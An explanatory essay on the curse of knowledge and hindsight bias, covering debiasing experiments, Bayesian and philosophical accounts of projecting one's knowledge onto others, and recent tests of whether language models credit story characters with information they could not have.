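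If people correct step by step, more time should help, and the students in Epley and colleagues' second experiment showed no significant bias when they could take as long as they liked. But the students in the first experiment were strongly biased even though they weren't in a hurry either. Epley and colleagues suspect the instructions made the difference, because those in the second experiment explicitly told the unhurried students to take their time.

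In their third experiment, Epley and colleagues had 61 students taste Coke and Pepsi after being told which was which, then estimate how many people could tell the drinks apart without that information. In a separate test, only half of uninformed tasters could. Students with no incentive guessed 65 percent. Those who could win a $50 gift certificate for the most accurate answer guessed 54 percent on average, which was not significantly different from the truth. The researchers see this as evidence that effort helps people correct the bias further.

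By contrast, Tullis and Feder cite a study by Kennedy in which rewards and penalties did not reduce bias in accounting decisions. The 1989 market study also found that paid participants were biased, but it had no unpaid group, so it cannot show whether the bias would have been larger without payment. The results may differ because the right answer is easier to see in some tasks than in others. People who think a little harder may notice that a random guess between two cups is right half the time, but someone trying to forget a company's earnings has no such figure to aim for.

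### Considering alternatives

People who know how something turned out might correct further by thinking of other ways it could have gone, but the fluency account predicts that this can backfire. If they struggle to think of alternatives, the difficulty may make those alternatives seem unlikely. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002) that having to list many alternative outcomes increased hindsight bias.

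People may fail to consider that someone else doesn't know what they know. Beattie and Beattie (2023), in *Political polarization*, studied this in judgments of political opponents. Participants who judged a single opponent gave about the same rating whether or not that opponent knew the facts they knew. Other participants, who compared informed and uninformed opponents, judged the uninformed ones more favourably. Their ratings of opponents in general were closer to their ratings of the informed ones. People seem able to make allowances for ignorance but often don't think to do so unless a comparison prompts them, which fits the idea that they attribute their own knowledge to others by default. In another experiment, an "epistemological treatment" intended to counter the bias made participants' judgments of someone who disagreed with them more favourable. This could reflect a better grasp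 of what the other person knew, or just more goodwill.

Tullis and Feder tried to make people's own knowledge less prominent. In their third experiment, students no longer had to answer each question before estimating how many others could. They only read the questions, half of which came with answers, and their estimates did not rise significantly over three rounds even though they were learning. When the fourth experiment compared the two procedures directly, studying raised estimates only slightly less for students who did not have to answer first. These students also relied less on their own knowledge, but they were no better at telling hard questions from easy ones. Tullis and Feder conclude that people lack good information about what others know, and that ignoring their own knowledge does not provide it.

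### Imagining another view, or asking

The same problem limits the most common advice, which is to put yourself in the other person's place. Damen and colleagues tested this advice in *Can the curse of knowing be lifted?* (2020) by telling readers to focus on another person's point of view. According to Tullis and Feder, the instruction did not reduce the bias, whether it came before or during the judgment. This is mild evidence against the anchoring account, on which a reminder that the other person sees things differently should have prompted readers to correct further. It is only mild because readers may already have thought they had corrected enough. *Lifting the curse of knowing*, by many of the same researchers, reports that feedback did improve perspective-taking, although it had not noticeably helped in the 1989 experiment. Hinds's attempts to improve experts' predictions with memories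 and lists had also largely failed.

Eyal, Steffel and Epley, in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), ran 25 experiments on whether telling people to imagine another person's perspective helps them understand that person. The tasks included reading emotions from faces, detecting lies and predicting a spouse's preferences. Most people expected the instruction to help, but it did not reliably improve accuracy and, if anything, slightly reduced it overall. Participants became less egocentric, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. In the final experiment, talking to the other person about their views improved predictions, but only imagining those views did not.

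Most of these tasks gave participants no privileged information, so they are not direct tests of the curse of knowledge. They do show that reducing egocentrism is different from improving accuracy. All three accounts describe how people's own knowledge distorts their judgment, but even someone who could suppress that knowledge completely would still have to find out what the other person thinks. Asking is usually the best way, if the other person is available and willing to answer honestly.

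### Judging before knowing

Another approach is to keep the information from people until they have recorded a first judgment. Forensic scientists call one version of this sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner studies the print from the crime scene and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. Otherwise the examiner may find matching details in a smudge, much as the students in Epley and colleagues' study heard a phrase in a backwards song once they knew what to listen for. To judge the radiologist who missed a tumour, a hospital could ask another radiologist to read the original X-ray, mixed in with others, without saying which patient later turned out to have cancer.

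All three accounts predict that withholding information from the interpreter should work. Someone who doesn't know the answer has nothing to suppress or correct for, and the answer can't feel easy to them. Withholding information is therefore a promising remedy, but a poor way to test which account is right, because all three predict the same result.

A finding by Bernstein and colleagues is more informative, because the benefit carried over to later judgments. In their second experiment, 64 students judged some muffled words after hearing the clear version and others without it. Those who started with the clear versions estimated that 50 percent of their peers would identify those words, compared with 36 percent for the words they later heard only in muffled form. Students who did the task in the opposite order showed no significant difference, with reported averages that imply estimates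 of about 42 and 40 percent. Struggling with the first set of words had apparently taught them how hard the task was, and they allowed for this when judging the second. Bernstein and colleagues see this as support for fluency, because people who know how hard the task is can discount the misleading ease. The result would also fit anchoring, since experience of the task gives people a better idea of how far to correct. It is harder to explain by inhibition, because the students still knew the answers to the later words and had not practiced suppressing them.

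Withholding information does not always help, however. Ghrear reports two experiments that reduced the role of children's own knowledge in judging someone else's perspective. In the false-belief study, three-year-olds did much better when nobody told them where the object was, but in the other experiment children did no better. An examiner who sees less may also miss something that matters, so a first judgment is most useful if the examiner can revise it and has to explain the change.

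Sometimes no procedure can hide the outcome from judges, because everyone already knows it. In March 2009, six scientists and a former official met in the Italian city of L'Aquila and concluded that nobody could predict whether a major earthquake was coming. Six days later, one killed about 300 people. An Italian court sentenced the group to six years in prison for failing to warn the public adequately, although the ruling was later overturned. Bernstein and colleagues see hindsight bias in the verdict, but the court may also have had other reasons to fault the warnings.

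## Is it a mistake to assume that others know what you know?

The judges in L'Aquila knew about an earthquake that had not yet happened when the scientists met, so they could not reasonably assume that the scientists had known about it. Most of what we know is more widely shared. If you know that your street will be closed tomorrow, your neighbours probably know too, because they walk past the same signs. In such cases it is sensible to guess that others know what you know, and some psychologists and philosophers have defended this kind of guess.

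### Your own answer as evidence

One defence began with the false consensus effect. Ross and colleagues defined the effect in relative terms, so it occurs whenever people who make a choice think it is more common than other people do, even if nobody overestimates how common it is. In one of their examples, parents who abuse their children could underestimate how common abuse is and still show the effect, as long as other parents underestimate it more.

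The psychologists Robyn Dawes and Stephen Hoch argued that good statistical reasoning would produce the same difference. Krueger and Clement (1994) illustrate this with a woman who enjoys Bergman films and her fiancé, who dislikes them. She thinks the films are more popular than he does. If she had drawn a blue chip from an urn of unknown contents and he had drawn nothing, she should give a higher estimate than he does of the share of blue chips. Her taste in films is also a draw from a population. At least one of them must be wrong about how popular Bergman is, but both may have reasoned well.

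We can work out how much one answer should count. Suppose you know nothing about other people's opinion of a film, and think that every possible share of people who like it, from 0 to 1, is equally likely. Before you consult your own taste, your best estimate of the share is 1/2. Then you notice that you like the film. If the true share is p, the chance that a randomly chosen person likes it is also p, so Bayes' rule weights each possible share by p. A share of 80 percent now gets four times the weight of a share of 20 percent. With both integrals running from 0 to 1, the new estimate is

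expected share = ∫ p × p dp / ∫ p dp = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

Someone who dislikes the film should get 1/3 by the same method, so two people who reason perfectly can disagree by 33 percentage points.

Projecting one's own answer like this can also make people more accurate. If 80 percent of people like the film, the 80 percent who guess 2/3 are off by 13 points and the 20 percent who guess 1/3 are off by 47, for an average error of 20 points. If everyone ignored their own taste and guessed 1/2, they would all be off by 30. Projection helps here because most people belong to the majority, but it makes guesses worse when opinion is evenly split, because 1/2 is then the correct answer. In *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, Hoch (1987) challenged the usual assumption that people rely too heavily on their own attitudes, and investigated when doing so makes their predictions worse.

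The defence is weaker when people have other evidence. If you liked a film and already know that ten of 20 randomly chosen people did too, your own opinion should move your estimate of the share who liked it only from 11/22 to 12/23, or about two points. Krueger and Clement accept that people should use their own answer as evidence but think people overuse it. They call the effect "an ineradicable and egocentric bias" in their paper's subtitle.

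### Private facts are a bad sample

The same calculation applies to landmarks and trivia questions, where knowing an answer is some evidence that others know it too. However, it assumes that you were more likely to know the answer if many people know it. That is no longer true if an experimenter tells you the answer. You would have learned it whether 5 percent of people knew it or 95 percent, so every possible share keeps its original weight:

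expected share = ∫ p × 1 dp / ∫ 1 dp = 1/2

Being told the answer gives you no reason to raise your estimate of what others know, except to the extent that the answer itself reveals how obscure it is. The statistical defence therefore doesn't apply to Fischhoff's students, the traders who saw the actual earnings, or the readers who knew that Mark's meal was terrible. The law of iterated expectations implies that they should have ignored what they had been told.

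Many everyday cases fall in between. A dentist's knowledge of teeth is a fair sample of what dentists know, but a poor sample of what patients know. People also forget where they learned things. Suppose you know an answer, can't remember whether someone told it to you privately, and think there was an even chance that they did. Your estimate should then be 5/9, or about 56 percent, which lies between the 1/2 for a planted fact and the 2/3 for ordinary knowledge. Some projection is reasonable if you have forgotten the source, even though it will mislead you whenever the source was private.

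The philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2012), in *Mindreading in Gettier Cases and Skeptical Pressure Cases*, offers a more general reason not to worry too much about this assumption. People in conversation tend to notice the same things and share the same doubts, and they often point out what the other has missed. If so, using our own thinking as a model of other people's will usually give the right result. Experiments that give participants a fact the other person lacks test this habit where it is bound to fail. They can show that people keep projecting their own knowledge when they shouldn't, but not how often this causes trouble in ordinary life.

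### Charity and humanity

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued that interpreters have to assume agreement, calling this charity "not an option, but a condition of having a workable theory" of what someone means. An interpreter who starts out knowing neither a stranger's meanings nor the stranger's beliefs has no other way to work out either. As Piers Rawling points out, this makes "charity" a misnomer, because an interpreter who refuses to apply the principle can't interpret anyone.

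Davidson also thought that we can make sense of a mistake only against a background of true beliefs. To say that Sally is wrong about where her ball is, we have to assume that she is right about many other things, for example that she has a ball, that there is a box in the room, and that balls don't usually move by themselves. If she were wrong about all of that too, it would be hard to say in what sense her mistake was about the ball.

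None of this rules out particular errors. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and your companion admires the handsome yawl. (Ketches and yawls are sailing boats that look much alike but differ in the position of the smaller mast.) Your companion may have mistaken one for the other, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, Davidson thinks it more plausible that he uses the word "yawl" differently from you. So even Davidson's interpreter has to consider what the speaker could see.

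Grandy made the speaker's position central to interpretation. Under his principle of humanity, we should prefer to interpret a speaker as making an understandable mistake rather than as being right for no reason we can explain. The example of the man with the martini illustrates this with a sentence whose meaning we already know. An invented case shows that the choice between interpretations can also affect what we take a word to mean.

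Suppose you are learning a hunter's language. You have heard him say "gavo" nine times, each time with a duck in view. The tenth time, he is looking at a wooden decoy that you put on the lake that morning. From the bank, it looks exactly like a duck. If you only want to make as many of his statements true as possible, you should conclude that "gavo" means "duck or decoy". All ten statements are then true, and he correctly believes that there is a duck or a decoy on the lake. Under the principle of humanity, you instead ask what you would have thought in his place, without knowing about the decoy. You would have thought it was a duck. So "gavo" means "duck", nine of his statements are true, and the tenth expresses a false belief.

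The choice affects what you expect him to do, and what you think he wants if he raises his gun. If he wades out, picks up the decoy and stops calling it a gavo, the principle of humanity has given the better interpretation. Davidson would presumably have reached the same conclusion as Grandy, since the hunter's mistake is so easy to explain. They differ less over cases like this than the names of their principles suggest. An interpreter who simply counts true statements would misread the hunter.

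### Is the curse of knowledge misapplied charity?

The curse of knowledge is a different mistake from taking charity too far, although in both cases an interpreter uses their own beliefs as a guide to someone else's. According to the principle of charity, most of what a person believes is true, but that person may still be unaware of most truths. Nearly everything Sally believes about the room may be correct, even though there are thousands of facts about it that she has never considered. You can be as charitable to her as Davidson wanted without supposing that she knows about the basket. People under the curse of knowledge mistakenly infer that she probably believes something because it is true and they know it.

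The experiments also don't fit the idea well. Charity is a way of working out meanings and beliefs together when both are unknown, but Vicki says nothing that needs interpreting, and the participants have read exactly what she saw. If they were applying charity by mistake, we might expect them to credit her with the true belief outright, but their ratings shifted by only a few points when they knew where the violin was. And misplaced charity wouldn't explain why people who don't know the answer to a familiar question think that others know it.

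The director task is a better fit, because a listener who reaches for the hidden roll of tape makes the same mistake as an interpreter who takes Paul to be talking about the philosopher in the garden. But some of those listeners believed the director thought something else was in the bag, so they seem to have made a slip rather than followed a bad principle of interpretation.

Grandy's principle is the better guide when knowledge is unequal, but it is hard to follow. You have to imagine what you would believe without your extra knowledge, and the curse makes that difficult. Someone who put out the decoy may look at it from the bank, notice how stiffly it floats, and sincerely conclude that anyone would have seen through it. You also have to know the speaker's position, such as where the hunter was standing.

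Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows everything about the world, including what would lead a speaker to accept any given sentence. This interpreter would have to use charity like anyone else, and so would find the speaker mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. Since an omniscient interpreter's standards are correct, Davidson concluded that the speaker must really be mostly right. Someone who knew everything may not need charity, but even if they did, the argument doesn't support the idea that the speaker shares the interpreter's knowledge. The interpreter would have more private facts to project onto others than anyone else, but would also have all the information needed to avoid projecting them, such as the fact that Sally was out of the room when the ball moved. Whether the interpreter avoided the mistake would depend on whether they used that information.

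### Does raising a doubt take knowledge away?

The curse of knowledge normally leads people to overestimate what others know. Nagel proposed that a related bias can make us say that people know less than they do. Suppose John is looking at a red table in a furniture shop, under normal lighting, and believes that it is red. Most people agree that he knows it is red. But if they are told that a white table under red light would look exactly the same to him, and that he has not checked the lights, they become less willing to say that he knows, although the lighting is still normal and he has the same evidence as before.

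Philosophers disagree about why. Contextualists hold that the standard for correctly saying that someone "knows" something depends on the conversation, and rises when people discuss possible errors. Invariantists hold that the standard stays the same, so they need another explanation. Some, including Timothy Williamson and John Hawthorne, have suggested that mentioning a possible error makes it seem more likely than it is. *Knowledge Ascription and the Psychological Consequences of Thinking about Errors* (Nagel, 2010) rejected this suggestion. People tend to judge easily imagined events as likely, but events that are hard to imagine can seem less likely after someone mentions them. Warning people about this bias also weakens it, yet philosophers who have discussed such stories for years still feel inclined to say that John doesn't know.

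Nagel argues that readers who are worried about red lights treat John as if he were worried too. Someone with that worry would normally glance up at the lights before deciding. If he made up his mind without looking, he was probably in a hurry, distracted or thinking wishfully, and a belief formed that way doesn't seem good enough to count as knowledge. If this is right, readers have misread John, and invariantists can dismiss their judgment as an illusion.

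Alexander, Gonnerman and Waterman, in *Salience and Epistemic Egocentrism*, tested this account. They first confirmed the effect, which several earlier studies of similar stories had not found. Forty people recruited online rated how far they agreed that John knows the table is red, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The average was 5.50 for the plain story and 3.78 for the one that mentions red lighting.

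The researchers then varied what John was aware of. If readers already treat him as sharing their worry, it should make little difference whether he actually has it. They gave 187 people one of four versions of the story, with these average ratings:

| | No mention of John thinking about the lighting | John thinks about it but doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the narrator mentions red lighting | 3.93 | 3.78 |
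| Mary mentions it to John | 3.50 | 3.56 |

The differences between the versions were not significant, as Nagel's account predicts. But contextualists would expect a similar pattern, because on their view the standard rises in the reader's conversation, whatever John is thinking. The ratings were somewhat lower when Mary spoke up, and the groups were too small to rule out a real difference of half a point or more.

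In a more direct test, 93 people said both whether John knew the table was red and whether he was considering the possibility of a white table under a red light. Those who thought he was considering it were less inclined to say that he knew, but the correlation was only −0.21, so one answer accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in the other. Alexander and colleagues suggest that people may project their worries unconsciously and so be unable to report it accurately. That is possible, but it makes the account harder to test.

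In their last study, they tested whether people who enjoy thinking hard are less prone to the effect. Among 126 participants, the doubt lowered ratings by 1.27 points for those who scored high on a questionnaire measuring this enjoyment and by 1.60 points for those who scored low, which was not a reliable difference. But as few as 15 people in each group read a given story, so they could have missed a moderate difference. Alexander and colleagues also point out that if projection is only a small part of the explanation, ratings could fall even among people who don't project at all.

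### A bias that is too weak, or the wrong one

The strength of the effect raises a problem for Nagel's account. If we treat the plain story as the uninformed case, and the version in which Mary speaks up and John thinks about it as the informed one, the bias index is (5.50 − 3.93) / (5.50 − 3.56), or about 0.8. This figure is rough because the 5.50 comes from a different group of people. On Nagel's account, readers would have to treat John almost as if he fully shared their worry. Knowing where Vicki's violin was had a far smaller effect on adults.

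Dimmock makes this objection in detail in *Knowledge, Belief, and Egocentric Bias*. One of his examples is a 1988 study by Baron and Hershey, whose participants rated a doctor's decision to perform a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. The scale ran from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Across this and similar cases, the average rating was 0.7 points higher when the outcome was good than when it was bad. If participants had treated the decision-makers as knowing the outcome in advance, the difference should have been close to 6.

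The stories that Alexander and colleagues used may avoid this objection, because the basic version doesn't reveal whether John is thinking about the lights. A reader who assumes that he is has not ignored anything in the story, and might reasonably wonder why else the narrator would mention the lights. This is closer to guessing whether a neighbour has seen a road sign than to forgetting that Sally left the room. Dimmock accepts that readers may fully project their worries in such cases. His harder case adds John's wife, Alice, who is looking at the same table and is clearly not thinking about the lighting. It still seems right for John to say that she doesn't know the table is red. A weak bias could make readers overestimate how much evidence she needs, but her evidence is good, so it should often still seem enough.

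Dimmock also argues that readers know for certain that the table is red, and that this second piece of privileged information should push them the other way. If they project some of that certainty onto Alice, she should seem better placed to know its colour than she is, and the two biases might cancel out. Nagel had answered a similar objection by saying that we can't imagine someone using the truth of a claim as evidence for that same claim. But Fischhoff's students had no reason to think that an uninformed reader would use the outcome of the war as evidence either, and their estimates still moved toward it.

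Nagel herself raises a further objection, with Smith, in *The Psychological Context of Contextualism* (2016). If readers think someone has ignored a live worry, they should also think the person's belief is unjustified, but mostly they don't. In an earlier study by Nagel and two colleagues, people rated how justified a character's belief was on a scale from 1 (completely justified) to 7 (completely unjustified). The average was 1.55 for plain stories and 2.03 for stories that raised a doubt. The difference was significant, but people still thought the beliefs were justified.

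By 2012, Nagel had another reason to revise the account. Suppose a woman, Wanda, glances at a station clock that shows 4:15. The time is correct, but the clock stopped two days ago. Most philosophers think that she doesn't know the time, because she was right only by luck. But readers of this story are thinking about whether the clock works, which hasn't occurred to Wanda. If projection makes their judgment about the red table an illusion, it might make their judgment about the stopped clock an illusion too, and few philosophers would accept that.

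In Nagel's revised view, readers judge John against their own, more careful way of thinking and mark him down for falling short of it. They need not suppose that he shares their worry. They can then ask whether he needed to be so careful. John didn't, because the lighting was normal and a glance was enough, but Wanda did, because she could have found out that the clock had stopped only by checking further. Another philosopher, Gerken, also doesn't appeal to projection in *Salient Alternatives and Epistemic Injustice in Folk Epistemology*. He argues that people tend to treat any possibility that has their attention as one that a person must rule out to know something, even when it is too far-fetched to matter.

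These later explanations fit the justification ratings better than Nagel's does. If either is right, the red table case is not an example of the curse of knowledge. Readers could understand what John believes and what he has never considered, and still hold him to a standard he had no reason to meet.

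## Do language models give characters knowledge they lack?

Like human readers, a language model given the story of John in the furniture shop has information that John lacks. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The prompt, which is the text that a user or another program gives the model, can include facts that a character has no way of knowing. This makes the model a better-informed interpreter, and researchers can test it on the same stories as people. Recent models do very well when asked directly what a character believes, but many do much worse when they have to use the answer, for example to predict what the character will do or to speak as that character.

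### Vicki's violin again

Yongsatianchot (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, gave the violin task to three OpenAI models in five settings. The study tested GPT-5, the company's flagship in 2025, at three levels of reasoning effort, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, in one setting each. As in Birch and Bloom's study, the violin's new place was either unstated, the purple container, or the red container, which now stood where the violin had been. The study varied the names, objects and colours and ran each combination five times, for a total of 1,350 trials.

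GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability of about 100 percent and the red one 0, whichever version it read and however much it reasoned, so its bias index is 0. People are much less certain, but mostly for reasons other than the curse of knowledge. Even Birch and Bloom's students who did not know where the violin was gave the blue container only 71 percent.

The older models made different mistakes. GPT-4o-mini gave blue only 12 to 35 percent and spread the rest over the other containers, as if the question were where the violin might be. In a sense this credits the character with knowing that her violin has moved, but a model that simply gave her its own information would have put 100 percent on the container the story named. GPT-4o gave blue about 77 percent when the story named the new container and 43 percent when it did not, the opposite of what the curse predicts. When the story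 named the container, GPT-4o's errors usually put 100 percent on whatever now stood in the old spot. If the violin is in the red container, that error looks exactly like the curse of knowledge, but GPT-4o made the same error in the purple version, which the curse does not explain.

Yongsatianchot also asked the models to predict how people would answer. GPT-5 predicted that they would give blue 80 to 85 percent, but the actual averages were roughly 60 to 70. In 15 to 21 percent of cases, depending on the level of effort, its reasoning mentioned that participants' own knowledge might affect their answers. It referred to research findings far more often, in 46 to 62 percent of cases, typically to studies in which 80 to 90 percent of people choose the original container, though those studies mostly used two containers, not four. GPT-5's training data evidently included the literature on false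 beliefs, and the model may have learned the right answer to this kind of story from it. Changing the names and colours doesn't rule that out.

Yongsatianchot suggests that lacking the bias could be a weakness, since a system that expects people to reason perfectly will sometimes predict them badly. That is true in general, but it matters little in the violin task because the human bias there is so small.

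### How do models get false beliefs right?

Writing new stories can reduce the problem of familiarity. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 192 passages written from scratch for a 2023 study. In each passage, someone leaves an object in one place and another person moves it while the first person is either present or absent. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the two places.

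Only 14 of the 41 models (34 percent) reliably took account of whether John had seen the move. The best, a version of OLMo 2, was right 74.5 percent of the time and the average model 56.4 percent, where guessing would score 50. People who completed the same sentences were right 82.7 percent of the time. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size, but even the largest models were small by current standards and came from families that first appeared between 2023 and 2024, so we can't infer much about today's leading systems. The errors also don't establish a curse of knowledge, because a model that ignores whether John was in the room may favour either the book's real location or whichever place the passage mentioned last.

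*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines how two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, get such stories right. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before its owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In the paired story, she watches it move. The researchers studied attention heads, small model components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They copied one head's output from one story into the model's processing of the other and measured how much this shifted the model's answer.

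Some heads in the middle layers responded to whether Alice's belief was out of date. Other heads, closer to the output, retrieved the name of the street. In Qwen, the heads that detected an outdated belief also responded to an outdated photograph of the truck, and to computer code in which one variable keeps its old value after another changes. Adding the signal for an outdated photograph to stories about Alice shifted the answers at least as much as adding the signal from belief stories. These models seem to have a general way of detecting that a record no longer matches the world, and to treat a belief as one kind of record.

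Sahin and colleagues take this as evidence against simple memorisation, although they accept that a sufficiently abstract template could produce the same results. They also point out that success on simple stories is fragile. Sclar and colleagues generated difficult stories in which people come and go, move things and talk to each other, and GPT-4o answered 9 percent of the questions correctly.

Detecting an outdated record also wouldn't help when a person has never had any belief about the fact in question, which is often the case. Alice, by contrast, once had a true belief about the truck, so the story contains an old location for the model to retrieve.

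### From what Mary knows to what Mary does

Suppose a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. This is one of 1,147 two-sentence stories that Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, used to test language models. Each comes with three questions. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the chips or report them? If she pays, is that reasonable? Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. The 2026 version of the study covers 21 models, including these:

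| Model (year of release) | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The models almost always recognised that Mary didn't know about the mould, but often predicted that she would act as if she did. GPT-4o called choices like hers unreasonable about 85 percent of the time. This resembles the employer who knows how a decision turned out and blames the person who made it. The judgment question is somewhat more ambiguous than the behaviour question, because someone who calls buying mouldy chips unreasonable may only mean that it is a bad idea given the mould.

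In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box. Asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Its reasoning assumed that the neighbour knew or suspected a snake was inside. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on predicting behaviour only to 63 percent. The score rose to 83 percent when the prompt included GPT-4o's own answer about what the character knew, and the same reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 97 percent.

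Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B was right 99.4 percent of the time about awareness but only 28.9 percent about behaviour, and a reminder raised its behaviour score to 63.2 percent. Showing it an answered question from the same set of scenarios improved that score about as much, but made its judgments worse. Much of the gap therefore seems to arise because the model doesn't take the character's ignorance into account, even when it can report it. Gu and colleagues had measured the same model at 88.1 percent on awareness and 38.5 percent on behaviour, so the figures depend on the method.

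Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, made the task harder by basing it on human-written stories. In one, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus. Deep in the bushes, Rufus stops beside a person who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark checks the time and calls the dog. The question is whether Mark will look for Rufus or call 911. Yang and colleagues wrote 500 questions like this. They never asked what a character knew, and the stories contained no explicit hint that it mattered.

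Two people who each tried a sample of 50 questions averaged 92 percent. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 69 percent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 67 percent, GPT-5.4 scored 61 and GPT-4o scored 49, which is no better than guessing. More reasoning barely helped GPT-5, which scored 57 percent at low effort and 58 at high. Telling models to pay attention to what the characters knew raised scores by 14.8 points on average, and the best model reached 85 percent.

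Yang and colleagues argue that false-belief stories are easier because they describe two states of the world, so a model only has to choose between them. Mark's story has just one fact, which he has never been in a position to know. This explanation would fit the mechanism that Sahin and colleagues found, because Mark has no outdated belief to detect. But the errors could also come from the conventions of fiction, where an injured stranger in the bushes is usually found. A model that predicts how such stories usually continue could have Mark call for help without judging what he knows. The human score also comes from only two people, though the gap between it and the models' scores is too wide for that to explain.

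### Characters who repeat what they could not hear

Multiple-choice questions show little about how a model behaves when it writes freely. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models speak as characters in a game. Such games keep a record of who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character understands. They pass this record to the model along with everything that happens, so the model has information its character lacks.

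In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. A companion asks a nearby character, who doesn't understand Spanish, what the mechanics said. Gemma-4-31B, playing that character, replied that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse.

A character might also mention a warehouse by chance. To allow for this, Zhang wrote each of 480 scenes in two versions that differed only in the hidden fact. One version might have a mirror in the warehouse, for example, and the other a glove in the basement. The measure is called net use:

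net use = share of replies with the fact from their own version − share with the fact from the other version

If 70 percent of replies mention the object or place from their own version and 3 percent mention one from the other version, net use is 67 percentage points. Random guesses are equally likely to match either version, so they cancel out. Net use is 0 if the hidden fact makes no difference to what the character says, and 100 if every reply reveals it. Net use is therefore similar to the bias index multiplied by 100.

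Across 11 open-weight models, net use averaged 66.7 points when the character didn't know the language and 72.2 points when the record marked the speech as inaudible. No model scored below 45 points in either case. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, replies almost never named the right object or place.

In separate runs, Zhang asked the models whether the character could hear and understand the speech. Ten of the 11 were right about the language at least 87 percent of the time, and nine were right about hearing at least that often. Even in scenes where the model had answered correctly about the language, net use was still 68.4 points. In one reply, the character denied understanding the speech but still gave its topic: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

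The companion's question was partly responsible. Net use was 81.7 points when the companion asked what the others had said, which invites an answer, but it was still 50.1 points when the companion only asked what to do next. Making the record more explicit, by adding a sentence saying that the character didn't speak the language, lowered net use by 32.7 points, although it stayed between 39 and 69 points for six of the models.

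A second study used invented characters and more kinds of hidden information. Net use was 60.6 points for actions the character couldn't see and 72.0 for private messages sent to someone else. The leaks also affected what characters did. In a test similar to the violin task, four models chose which of two places their character would search. Changing the hidden fact to point to a different place raised the share of characters who searched there by 49 to 63 points. The comparable rise in adults' ratings was about 5 to 12 points.

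### Do newer and larger models keep the secret?

Zhang also tested six proprietary models current in October 2026, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model. The averages for the 11 smaller models are higher here than above because the companion always asked what the others had said. The first two columns of figures show net use in the original test. The last two show net use for inaudible speech in a shorter prompt with a differently organised record, before and after Zhang replaced four of the shorter prompt's features with those of the original prompt.

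| Model | Unknown language | Inaudible speech | Shorter prompt | Four features replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 | 67.2 |
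| 11 smaller open-weight models | 82 | 87 | 64 | 97 |

Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked anything in the original test. They passed on the same information about 99 percent of the time when the character could understand it, so the low leak rate wasn't due to a general refusal to share information. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, but its net use for unknown languages fell from 26.0 to 3.0 points at a higher reasoning effort.

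Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaked about as much as far smaller models. Among the smallest models, leaks increased with size. Net use in the Qwen3.5 family rose from 13.9 points for a model with 0.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to 82.7 for one with 9 billion. A very small model may leak little only because it doesn't understand the Spanish.

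Some models did well or badly depending on details that should make no difference. Gemma-4-31B never repeated inaudible speech in the shorter prompt, but changing only the layout of the record raised its net use of that speech to 62 points. Qwen3.8-27B went from 9 to 68 points when only the description of the character changed. Both results recurred in new scenes. A model that passes such a test in one format may therefore fail it in another, as two of the proprietary models also did.

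The wording of a test can also create an apparent failure. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, gave models that can process images a version of the director task. A picture shows numbered blocks on a table and a partition that hides the largest from the director, who says "move the largest block". Most of the GPT models seldom chose the hidden block. But when the prompt first asked which blocks the director could see, six of them chose it 12 to 88 percentage points more often, even though they mostly answered that question correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the study, answered only the version with the extra question and chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

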